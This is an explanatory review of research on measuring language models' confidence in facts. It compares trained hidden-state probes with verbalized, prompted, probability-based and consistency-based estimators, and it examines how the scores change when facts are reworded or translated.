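# Measuring factual confidence in language models with trained probes, and its instability under paraphrase

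## How the 2024 study measured a model's confidence in a fact

Factual confidence is an estimate of how likely a language model is to be right about a fact. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of making this estimate on eight openly available models. The most reliable was a trained probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. However, the probe's score for a fact often changed when the researchers reworded the fact.

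Such estimates matter because a language model, which predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked a Facebook chatbot trivia questions. It answered 29% of them in confident language, and only 14% of those answers were right. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers still need to know which answers to distrust. With a good enough confidence score, a system can flag a doubtful answer, withhold it or look the fact up. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a crude signal, the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject of a question, to decide when to look facts up. Fetching a passage of text only when the subject was obscure raised accuracy and cut the cost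 of querying GPT-3 by about half.

### Facts, statements and two kinds of confidence

Mahaut and colleagues define a fact as a piece of information that accurately represents a state of the world. Different sentences can state the same fact, as "Paris is a city in France" and "Paris is a French city" do, and a person who is sure of the first will not doubt the second. The researchers hold models to the same standard. They use only atomic facts, such as "The Louvre is in Paris", and exclude statements that combine several facts, such as "The Louvre is in Paris, which is in France".

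Confidence in a fact can mean two things. P(True) is the confidence that a statement given to the model is true, so "Paris is the capital of France" should score high and "Sydney is the capital of France" should score low. P(I know) is the confidence that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone, such as "What is the capital of France?"

The terms P(True) and P(I know) come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. That study used P(True) more narrowly, only for a model's judgment of whether its own answer was true. Some later papers keep this usage, and the difference matters because the study found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people. One of its examples shows how P(I know) should respond to relevant information. The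 largest model's score was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

### The five estimators

A trained probe takes as input a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. For P(True), Mahaut and colleagues fed a statement to the language model and passed the hidden states from its 24th layer to a feed-forward network with three fully connected layers, which outputs a score for the statement's truth. They trained this network for ten passes through the labelled examples, adjusting its weights to score true statements higher and false ones lower. The accompanying code, Amazon Science's *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, saves the hidden states before fitting the probe to them, so the language model itself does not change. For P(I know),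 the input is a question and the label is whether the model answers it correctly.

The design follows *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that this is an old misconception. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probes averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7b, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples gave about 54%.

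Results varied by layer. Both models have 32 layers, and the best results came from layer 20 in OPT and layer 16 in Llama 2. At layer 24, the averages were 69% for OPT and 76% for Llama 2. Mahaut and colleagues used layer 24 for every model but noted that the choice needs tuning, so some of their probes might have done better at another layer. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses the Azaria and Mitchell probe, but reads the hidden state at the final token, tries every layer on a separate set of examples and keeps the best one.

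Earlier studies had also predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Mielke and colleagues trained a predictor of correctness on their chatbot's internal representations and found that the question was enough for good predictions. Kadavath and colleagues added an output, called a "value head", to a language model and trained the whole model along with it. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. The 2024 study needs less computation, using only one answer per question, marked right or wrong.

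Kadavath and colleagues also warned that a classifier of this kind may learn how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is some evidence against this problem but doesn't rule it out.

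Sequence probability, the second estimator, needs no training. The model reads a text of n tokens and at each position assigns a probability to the token that actually follows. The score is the average of the logarithms:

(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + … + log p(token n, given all earlier tokens)]

The probability a model gives a sentence measures how expected its wording is, which depends only partly on whether the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". Part of that gap comes from the difference in length, which averaging over tokens corrects, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of how common the words are.

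Verbalized confidence is the level a model writes when asked. The prompt begins with "Provide your confidence level (on a scale of 1.0 to 10.0)", followed by the claim to rate, "the following statement is correct". The statement comes next, then the cue "Confidence level:", which the model completes. For questions, the claim to rate is "you can answer the following question". The researchers discarded replies without a number and rescaled the remaining scores.

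Surrogate token probability also uses a prompt, but the score comes from the model's token probabilities rather than its written answer. For a statement, the prompt is "Is the following statement true: [statement] (Yes/No/Maybe)?" For a question, it is "Do you know the answer to the following question: [question] (Yes/No/Maybe)?" The score is the log-probability of "Yes" as the next token. It does not directly use the probabilities of "No" and "Maybe".

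Output consistency is based on the assumption that a model that is confident in a fact will keep giving the same answer. Mahaut and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, each up to 25 tokens long, at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unadjusted. They then scored the answers in pairs with a separate entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, and used the average as the confidence score. The method needs something for the model to complete, so it gives P(I know) but cannot score a finished statement.

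Of the five methods, only the probe requires the model's weights, and only it requires labelled examples. (Some researchers have trained probes without labels, by contrasting opposite answers to yes/no questions, and Mahaut and colleagues put these in the same category.) Sequence probability and the "Yes" method need token probabilities, which a user can approximate by repeated sampling if the provider hides them. Verbalized confidence and consistency need only the model's text output, so they work on any commercial chatbot.

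For questions, the probe, the verbalized score, the "Yes" score and sequence probability all use only the question, while consistency uses the model's answers. Sequence probability is averaged over the question's tokens, on the reasoning that a model is more likely to answer correctly when it assigns the question a higher probability. In their survey of earlier work, however, Mahaut and colleagues describe sequence probability as a score for the model's output. A poor result for sequence probability on questions is therefore weak evidence of how well an answer's probability predicts that the answer is correct.

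### The statements, the questions and the models

The statements for P(True) came from T-REx, part of the LAMA benchmark, which *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced to test the factual knowledge in language models. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Victor Hugo, "was born in" and France, and a template turns the triple into a sentence. Mahaut and colleagues made a false version of each of the 34,000 true statements by replacing its object with a random one from the same relation, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". The false sentence is still grammatical, and its object is the same kind of thing as the original.

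Randomly swapping objects to make false statements can produce a few that are true but labelled false. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) counts 13,096 T-REx facts, well over a third of the total, in relations where one subject can have several correct objects. *BEAR* (2024) gives "shares border with" as an example. Swapping one of France's neighbours for another leaves the statement true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) argues more broadly that probing studies often rely on unrealistic synthetic data, which limits what they can show about text a model writes itself.

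For P(I know), the study used PopQA, a set of 14,000 short questions that Mallen and colleagues made from 16 types of Wikidata fact. Many are about little-known subjects. For example, one asks for George Rankin's occupation (politician). Each model answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and a question was labelled positive if the answer was correct, so the labels differ between models. Between about 11% and 27% of the questions were positive, depending on the model. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models sometimes use clues in names or give the most common answer, such as red when the question asks for a colour.

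Mahaut and colleagues split both datasets 80/20, which gave 54,000 training and 13,600 test statements for T-REx, and 11,000 training and 2,800 test questions for PopQA. Only the probe used the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that this gives it an advantage over methods that use no labelled examples. The split is also easier than the one Azaria and Mitchell used, because the probe is tested on the same kind of items it was trained on rather than on a new topic.

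The eight models, all from 2023, are the base and "Instruct" versions of Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a larger model in the Mistral family. The Instruct versions were trained further to follow instructions. The number in a model's name is its parameter count in billions. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters, arranged as eight "expert" subnetworks.

### Ranking and calibration

The five estimators produce numbers on different scales. The probe gives a score for truth, two others give log-probabilities, and the verbalized score starts as a number from 1 to 10. Mahaut and colleagues therefore compared only how each estimator ranks the cases. Suppose an estimator gives six statements the following invented scores.

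| Statement | Score | True? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Victor Hugo was born in France | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Oranjestad is a city in Aruba | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| Victor Hugo was born in China | 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| The atomic number of hydrogen is 34 | 0.05 | no | 3/6 | 3/3 |

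Anyone using the scores has to pick a cut-off and accept the statements that score above it. Precision is the share of accepted statements that are true, and recall is the share of all true statements that are accepted. At a cut-off of 0.85, the two accepted statements are both true, so precision is 1 and recall is 2/3. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 adds the third true statement and a false one, so recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 3/4.

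The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarizes precision and recall over all cut-offs. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each true statement, which here gives (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. A perfect ranking scores 1. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random ranking scores the share of positives in the data. Chance is therefore 0.5 on the balanced T-REx statements but only 0.11 to 0.27 on PopQA, so an AUPRC of 0.4 would be worse than chance on T-REx and well above it on PopQA.

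Many other studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and random scoring gives 0.5 whatever the share of positives. Pairing each true statement in the table with each false one gives nine pairs. The true statement scores higher in eight of them (the exception is Oranjestad against Sydney), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

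Neither AUPRC nor AUROC measures calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. About 70% of the statements that a calibrated estimator scores at 0.7 are true. Dividing every score in the table by ten would leave the order, the AUPRC and the AUROC unchanged, but "Paris is the capital of France" would then score below 0.1. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained P(I know) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic. The AUROC was 0.93, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, was 0.194, not far from the 0.25 that results from always guessing 0.5. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.99 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. A probe with an excellent AUPRC may likewise need rescaling before a score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that a statement is true.

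## How far ahead the trained probes were, and whether the lead has lasted

On the T-REx statements, the trained probe separated true from false better than the methods that needed no training. Mahaut and colleagues report that it led sequence probability by about 0.3 AUPRC on average. Sequence probability always scored above the chance level of 0.5 but was generally weak. Verbalized confidence came close to the probe on Mistral 7B Instruct. For every other combination of rival method and model, the probe led by at least 0.1.

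The performance of the two prompted methods, verbalized confidence and the probability of "Yes", varied a lot between models. Instruct models always did better with them than the corresponding base models, as expected, since both methods rely on the model to follow a request. On base models, sequence probability did better than both.

On the PopQA questions, the probes were again well ahead, and most other methods scored close to or below chance. Falcon 40B Instruct was the one exception. The probes also scored lower than they had on T-REx. The researchers suggest that a question alone gives a probe less information than a full statement, and that lucky guesses add noise to the labels.

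### From T-REx to PopQA

For a harder test than unseen items from the same dataset, the researchers took the probes trained on T-REx and ran them on statements made from PopQA, of the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]". Half of the statements had the right answer and half had an answer to another question of the same type, so chance was again 0.5. The T-REx scores below come from adding the reported drop to the PopQA score. (The paper has no row for Mixtral Instruct.)

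| Model | AUPRC on T-REx | AUPRC on PopQA statements | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Mahaut and colleagues give the range in their text as 0.62 to 0.81, omitting the 0.59 in their table, and call this substantial generalization. That description is fair for the three larger models, but the probes for Falcon 7B, Falcon 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

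### Precision at a fixed recall

Even an AUPRC above 0.9 doesn't show how many false statements a probe will accept, so the researchers also report precision at cut-offs that accept 90%, 70% or 50% of the true statements. At 90% recall on T-REx, the probes' precision was only 0.49 to 0.62.

These figures need correcting because the tables contain errors in both the preprint and the published conference version. Guessing should give a precision of 0.50 on the balanced T-REx set, but the weakest methods in the table score 0.32, which is what guessing would give if only 32% of the statements were true.

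If that is what happened, the probe did better than its precision suggests. In a set of 1,000 statements, 320 of them true, a probe with 90% recall accepts 288 true statements. At a precision of 0.60 it accepts 480 in all, so 192 are false, which is 28% of the 680 false statements. On a balanced set of 500 true and 500 false statements, the same probe would accept 450 true and about 141 false ones, for a precision of about 0.76. Even that looks slightly low for a probe with an AUPRC of 0.96, so the mismatch may have a further cause.

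In the table, verbalized confidence on Mistral 7B Instruct also scores only 0.30 to 0.32, no better than guessing. But by AUPRC it was the only other method that came close to the probe, so the two results are unlikely to both be correct.

In the PopQA table, all twelve numbers for Falcon 40B are identical to those in the T-REx table, which suggests a copying error. The researchers relied on that row to conclude that Falcon 40B did best on PopQA and that the best precision at 90% recall was about 0.60 on both datasets. Without the row, the best PopQA precision at 90% recall is 0.27. The error may extend to the main results. The researchers report that their best PopQA probe scored about 0.1 AUPRC below their best T-REx probe, which implies a score of about 0.86, but none of the other seven rows is compatible with an AUPRC much above 0.7.

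Those seven rows show that the probes were "most reliable" only relative to the other methods. At 50% recall, the probe's precision on PopQA ranged from 0.25 to 0.48, roughly two to four times the share of questions each model got right. A chatbot that answered only the questions above that cut-off would decline half of those it could have answered correctly, and more than half of its answers would still be wrong. At 90% recall, the probe for Mistral 7B had a precision of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for accepting every question.

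### Labels and timing

Later work suggests that much of the probe's lead comes from its labelled examples, an advantage Mahaut and colleagues concede. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares 22 ways of detecting false answers on 12 models. On the HaluBench benchmark, two supervised probes, including the Azaria and Mitchell design, reached an AUROC of up to 0.91. Every method without labels stayed near chance, including some that also use hidden states, so access to hidden states was not enough on its own.

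A useful probe doesn't need many labelled answers, though, at least if it is used on the kind of questions it was trained on. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 19 kinds of internal signal from five newer models, using seven datasets that included PopQA. Simple linear probes on hidden states were hard to beat when the training and test data matched. In the one model where the researchers varied the amount of training data, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers.

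The timing of the scores is a more serious problem for the PopQA comparison. Nearly every method scored only the question, but a user usually has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes that used hidden states from after the solution were better calibrated, at most layers, than probes that used states from before it.

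Waiting until the model has answered should help sequence probability even more, since it can then score the answer itself. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained over 2,000 probes in all and compared probes with the probability of the model's answer. It measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least confident ones are discarded, on a scale where discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, an Azaria and Mitchell probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 and the answer's probability scored 0.57. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.58 and the answer's probability 0.64. The probe had a clear lead only on long answers, where it scored 0.32 on both models and the answer's probability was no better than chance. For short factual questions, a good deal of the large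 gap reported in 2024 probably came from scoring the question instead of the answer.

### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

A probe's lead also depends on the kind of mistake it has to detect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a question with a correct or incorrect answer and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token. They compared the probe with other methods, including a prompting method they call P(True), in which they asked the model whether the answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes".

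The probes were far ahead on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions chosen because people often get them wrong. Their AUROC was 0.92 on Mistral 7B and 0.94 on Qwen2 7B, compared with 0.53 and 0.64 for P(True). Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.55 and 0.58. A model that has learned a misconception gives the wrong answer repeatedly and with little sign of doubt.

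The lead nearly disappeared on ordinary questions. The researchers compared P(True) on Qwen2 7B with a simple score based on whether a hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones. This score performs about as well as a trained probe.

| Dataset | P(True) prompting | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
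| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA here and 0.64 in the earlier comparison with the same model, so prompted scores can vary a lot between set-ups. Both are far below the internal score. Cho and colleagues accordingly make no general claim that internal signals are better. They also supplied the answers rather than letting the models write them, so they tested whether hidden states distinguish right from wrong answers, but not how well a probe would catch a model's own mistakes.

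### What a probe may be picking up

A probe can score well by learning which questions are hard for any model, as Kadavath and colleagues warned. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) checked for this directly in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with PopQA and SimpleQA for factual recall and two sets of mathematics problems for reasoning. They sampled ten answers to each question and had the probe predict, from the question alone, whether those answers would disagree with one another more than usual, rather than whether they would be correct.

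The researchers compared the probe with a classifier trained only on the words of the question, weighted by how distinctive each word was. They used the probe at its onset layer, the earliest layer where it did clearly better than chance. For factual recall, this was usually the first or second layer. The word-based classifier did at least as well as the probe at that layer in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set.

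This result applies to the early layers. At its best layer, the probe beat the word-based classifier in all 11 cases, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC, although choosing the best of 21 layers on about 100 questions inflates the probe's score. This suggests that a probe on PopQA gets much of its information from the question's wording and some more from the model's internal processing. PopQA has only 16 question types, so a few words reveal whether a question asks for a country's capital or an obscure person's occupation. Mahaut and colleagues did not compare their probes with a word-based classifier, and their PopQA probes may also have benefited from the wording.

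Ghosh and colleagues also compared how well three signals predicted correctness on the same 842 questions, including some in mathematics. Agreement among the ten samples did best, with a Brier score of 0.147 (lower is better), followed by the probe at 0.152 and verbalized confidence at 0.171. Always predicting the average accuracy of 28% would have scored 0.202. The probe came close to sample agreement though it was trained to predict disagreement, and a probe trained on correctness might have done better than both. Sampling also takes about ten times as much computation as the probe.

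### Transfer since 2024

The drop between T-REx and PopQA was an early sign of what is now the best-documented weakness of probes: they often do poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. Average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models, so some probes were worse than guessing. On another dataset, HaluEval, the scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.47.

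The hidden states still contained the information, since new probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98. But the direction that separates right from wrong answers had changed, and the directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost at right angles. Training on several datasets at once raised the average score on held-out datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. It barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which stayed at 0.56 or below. Those models are both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the results don't show which of the two matters.

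Stacey and colleagues found less benefit from mixed training data. The middle-layer probe that had scored 0.63 on Llama's short answers scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and 0.26 after training on a single dataset from the same task. On Gemma, the corresponding scores were 0.35 and 0.11. The answer's own probability needs no training, so its scores stayed at 0.57 on Llama and 0.64 on Gemma, higher than the probe's in every transfer test on short answers. Their evaluation differs importantly from Cho and colleagues' in that the models wrote their own answers.

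Other results are similar or worse. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), every detector tested did no better than chance on unfamiliar data. Srey and colleagues also found a clear drop in performance, especially between tasks with different formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. Performance dropped less for signals based on the model's output probabilities than for raw hidden states. A probe's lead on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to which method will work best on new data.

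### Stated confidence in newer models

Mahaut and colleagues expected the gap between probes and verbalized confidence to narrow as models became more capable and better at following instructions. Some recent results fit that prediction. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 100 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. After dropping one disputed question and correcting several answers wrongly marked as errors, they found that verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Using agreement with three further samples as the confidence measure gave much lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models repeated some of their mistakes every time.

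Those scores are based on nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Claude. With nine errors, each determines a ninth of the AUROC, so one very confident mistake could lower the score by about 0.11. The study shows that stated confidence can be good, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed, because it didn't include a probe.

Results from larger samples are less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question-answering agents built on models from six companies. Of 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) partly supports the 2024 prediction. Within each generation the larger model was better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, the worst in the study, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview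 scored 0.103. The old gap between probes and stated confidence remains for small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time. On questions where their stated confidence is close to chance, linear probes reach 0.6 to 0.8.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a probe with stated probabilities in a newer model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained to predict news events and state a probability for each answer. The probe, trained on the model's hidden states, was no better than the stated probabilities at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758), but it was much better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and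 accuracy, was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

On two general-purpose models from the GLM family, the probes were ahead in both ranking and calibration. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probes had an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691 and a calibration error of 0.102 against 0.255. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the ranking advantage was no longer statistically clear once the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had revealed the answer.

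Part of the calibration advantage again comes from labels, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and the researchers did not adjust the stated probabilities. Their mathematics experiment gives a fairer comparison. They trained one version of Qwen3 8B to state calibrated confidence, then rescaled that confidence using labelled examples. On competition problems unlike the probe's training data, the rescaled confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

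## What rewording a fact does to the confidence score

Most of the results so far come from tests that used one wording of each fact, so they don't show whether another wording would have received the same score. Mahaut and colleagues tested this by rewording their T-REx statements and PopQA questions and running the same estimators on the new versions, without retraining the probes or changing the prompts.

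The researchers had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, one of the eight models in the study, write ten paraphrases of each input. They allowed it to change words and sentence structure but not to add or omit details. They then removed duplicates and used an entailment model to check that each paraphrase and its original entailed each other. About eight paraphrases per input remained.

For example, "Michie Mee is a actress by profession" (the templates sometimes produce bad grammar) became "Michie Mee makes a living as an actress". "The Munsters was originally aired on Bravo network" became "The Munsters was first shown on Bravo". The series began on CBS, so both versions are false, as intended. But the check missed some flawed paraphrases. One version of the first statement calls Michie Mee "an artist who acts for a living", which adds that she is an artist. "In what city was Louis Renault born?" became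 "In what metropolis did Louis Renault make his appearance?", which a reader could easily misunderstand. Some of the changes in score may therefore reflect small changes in meaning.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

The researchers tested whether rewording made the methods less reliable overall by building ten new test sets, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase of every input. AUPRC varied by only 5% to 10% in absolute terms across these sets. The probe for PopQA questions varied most, with a standard deviation of at most about 3 percentage points.

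Scores for single facts were much less stable. For each T-REx statement, Mahaut and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the probe's normalized P(True) scores across the paraphrases. Many statements had a standard deviation close to 0, but many others ranged up to 0.5, and a few were near 0.7. On their conference poster, they report that the popularity of the object and the type of relation explain this instability only weakly.

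Scores were most stable for Mistral 7B and least stable for Falcon 7B Instruct. Yet the probe for Mistral 7B also lost the most AUPRC between T-REx and PopQA, so a probe whose scores stay stable under rewording may still do poorly on a new dataset. The researchers used only the probe to examine single facts, because it had performed best. Their results don't show whether the other estimators would have been more stable.

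The two findings are compatible because errors on different facts can offset each other. Suppose a probe has a 5% chance of getting any statement wrong in each wording, and its errors in different wordings are independent. In a test set of 13,600 statements, it would get about 680 wrong in each wording, give or take 25, so its error rate would hardly change. But its chance of getting a particular statement right in all eight wordings is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%, so it would get about 34% of the statements, nearly 4,600, wrong at least once.

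If the probe instead got the same 680 statements wrong in every wording, the error rate would again be 5%, but only 5% of statements would ever be affected. Overall performance doesn't show which case holds. Because the paraphrases are chosen at random, the ten test sets are also alike. If unusual word order lowered the probe's accuracy, for example, it would do so about equally in every set, so comparing the sets would not reveal the problem.

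Changes in models' answers offset each other in the same way. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks. They checked the paraphrases with a language model and an entailment model, and turned off random sampling so that only the wording could change the answer. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between being marked correct and incorrect.

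GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording and 52.7% when the researchers took the most common result across wordings. Yet the most common result differed from the original one for 16% of questions, and the wordings produced more than one result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) for 31%.

Changes to the prompt's format can have a similar effect. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the format of multiple-choice prompts while keeping the questions the same. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Pythia 12B's accuracy was 28.2%, give or take 0.4 points, but its answer changed at least once on 50.1% of questions. Like the 34% in the example above, the 50.1% tends to rise with the number of versions tried.

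Newer studies have had conflicting results on whether a probe's ranking always stays the same after rewording. Cho and colleagues used templates to make five versions of each correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answer. A probe on Qwen2 7B, trained only on the original versions, had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions that were not in its training data. In the part of the hidden states that separated correct from incorrect answers, the variance between these two groups was 17 times the variance between versions of the same answer. However, templates reword answers only mildly, and this kind of average can hide large changes for some answers.

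*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. A learned "honesty direction" in their hidden states had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back, so the amount of rewording doesn't explain the drop.

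### The size of the changes and their effect on decisions

For scores between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 is close to the maximum. The examples below use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of scores.

| Scores for one fact | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Four wordings at 0.8, four at 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Seven wordings at 1, one at 0 | 0.35 |
| Six wordings at 1, two at 0 | 0.46 |
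| Four wordings at 1, four at 0 | 0.53 |
| One wording at 1, one at 0 | 0.71 |

A fact with a standard deviation of about 0.5 has scores near 1 for roughly half its wordings and near 0 for the rest. A standard deviation of 0.7 is possible only with two wordings, since the maximum with three is 0.58. The few facts near 0.7 must therefore be ones for which almost no paraphrases passed the checks, and they are no more unstable than a fact with eight wordings, half scoring near 1 and half near 0.

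If a system accepts or rejects statements at a cut-off score, rewording a statement changes the decision only when it moves the score across the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, a small change from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses the decision. A larger change from 0.6 to 1 has no effect at that cut-off, but it would reverse the decision at a cut-off of 0.8.

The operator of such a system can still predict how many mistakes it will make if users' wordings resemble those in the test. Predicting which facts it will get wrong is much harder, and two people who enter the same claim in different words may get opposite results. Users can also reword a claim until the system accepts it. In the earlier example, a false statement has a 5% chance of passing in any one wording, but a 34% chance of passing at least once in eight wordings.

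Averaging the scores over several wordings should help. If errors were independent, the probe would misclassify fewer than one statement in 2,000 on four or more of eight wordings. Real errors probably tend to recur across wordings, which would reduce the benefit.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied averaging over paraphrases to multiple-choice questions, in a system that sets its cut-off from labelled examples. Qwen3 8B's confidence in the correct answer was much lower and more variable for the least favourable paraphrase than for the average. Part of the gap in confidence is inevitable, because the lowest score can never be higher than the average. The average's lower variability is more useful, because it makes a single cut-off work for more questions. Each additional wording requires another run of the model.

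### French and Polish

Translation changes nearly every word of a statement. Mahaut and colleagues translated the T-REx statements into French and Polish with Amazon Translate, checked 100 translations by hand and found almost no errors. They expected Polish to be harder for the models, since Falcon's developers report only limited ability in Polish and Mistral's developers don't mention it.

The probes, trained only on English, scored 0.73 to 0.91 AUPRC in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish; chance is 0.5 for both. Probes on the larger models and on Mistral 7B Instruct scored highest. According to the poster, the translated scores are within 0.10 of the English ones, but that can't be true of every model. The lowest reported English score was 0.87, so 0.73 in French is a drop of at least 0.14, and 0.61 in Polish is a drop of at least 0.26.

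The researchers also compared how the probe ranked the same statements in different languages, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | English and French | English and Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.35 |
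| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The order of the confidence scores stayed much the same across languages for the three larger models but often changed for the smaller ones, especially in Polish. Each correlation comes partly from the probe separating true from false statements in both languages, so the scores of single facts can change a lot even when the correlation is 0.9.

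For every model, a Friedman test found significant differences between the languages. This test checks whether scores for the same statements tend to be higher in one language than in another. With thousands of statements, even a tiny difference can be significant. If every French score were 0.02 below the English one, the rank correlation would be 1 and the Friedman test would still be significant. The test therefore gives little information about the size of the differences, but its result is a reason to check a cut-off chosen in English before using it in another language.

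### How other estimators compare

The most direct comparison of probes with other estimators comes from Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They tested ten methods on 11 models and four question-answering datasets, leaving out methods that need internal states for GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. They defined three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence score when the instruction changes but the answer keeps its meaning.
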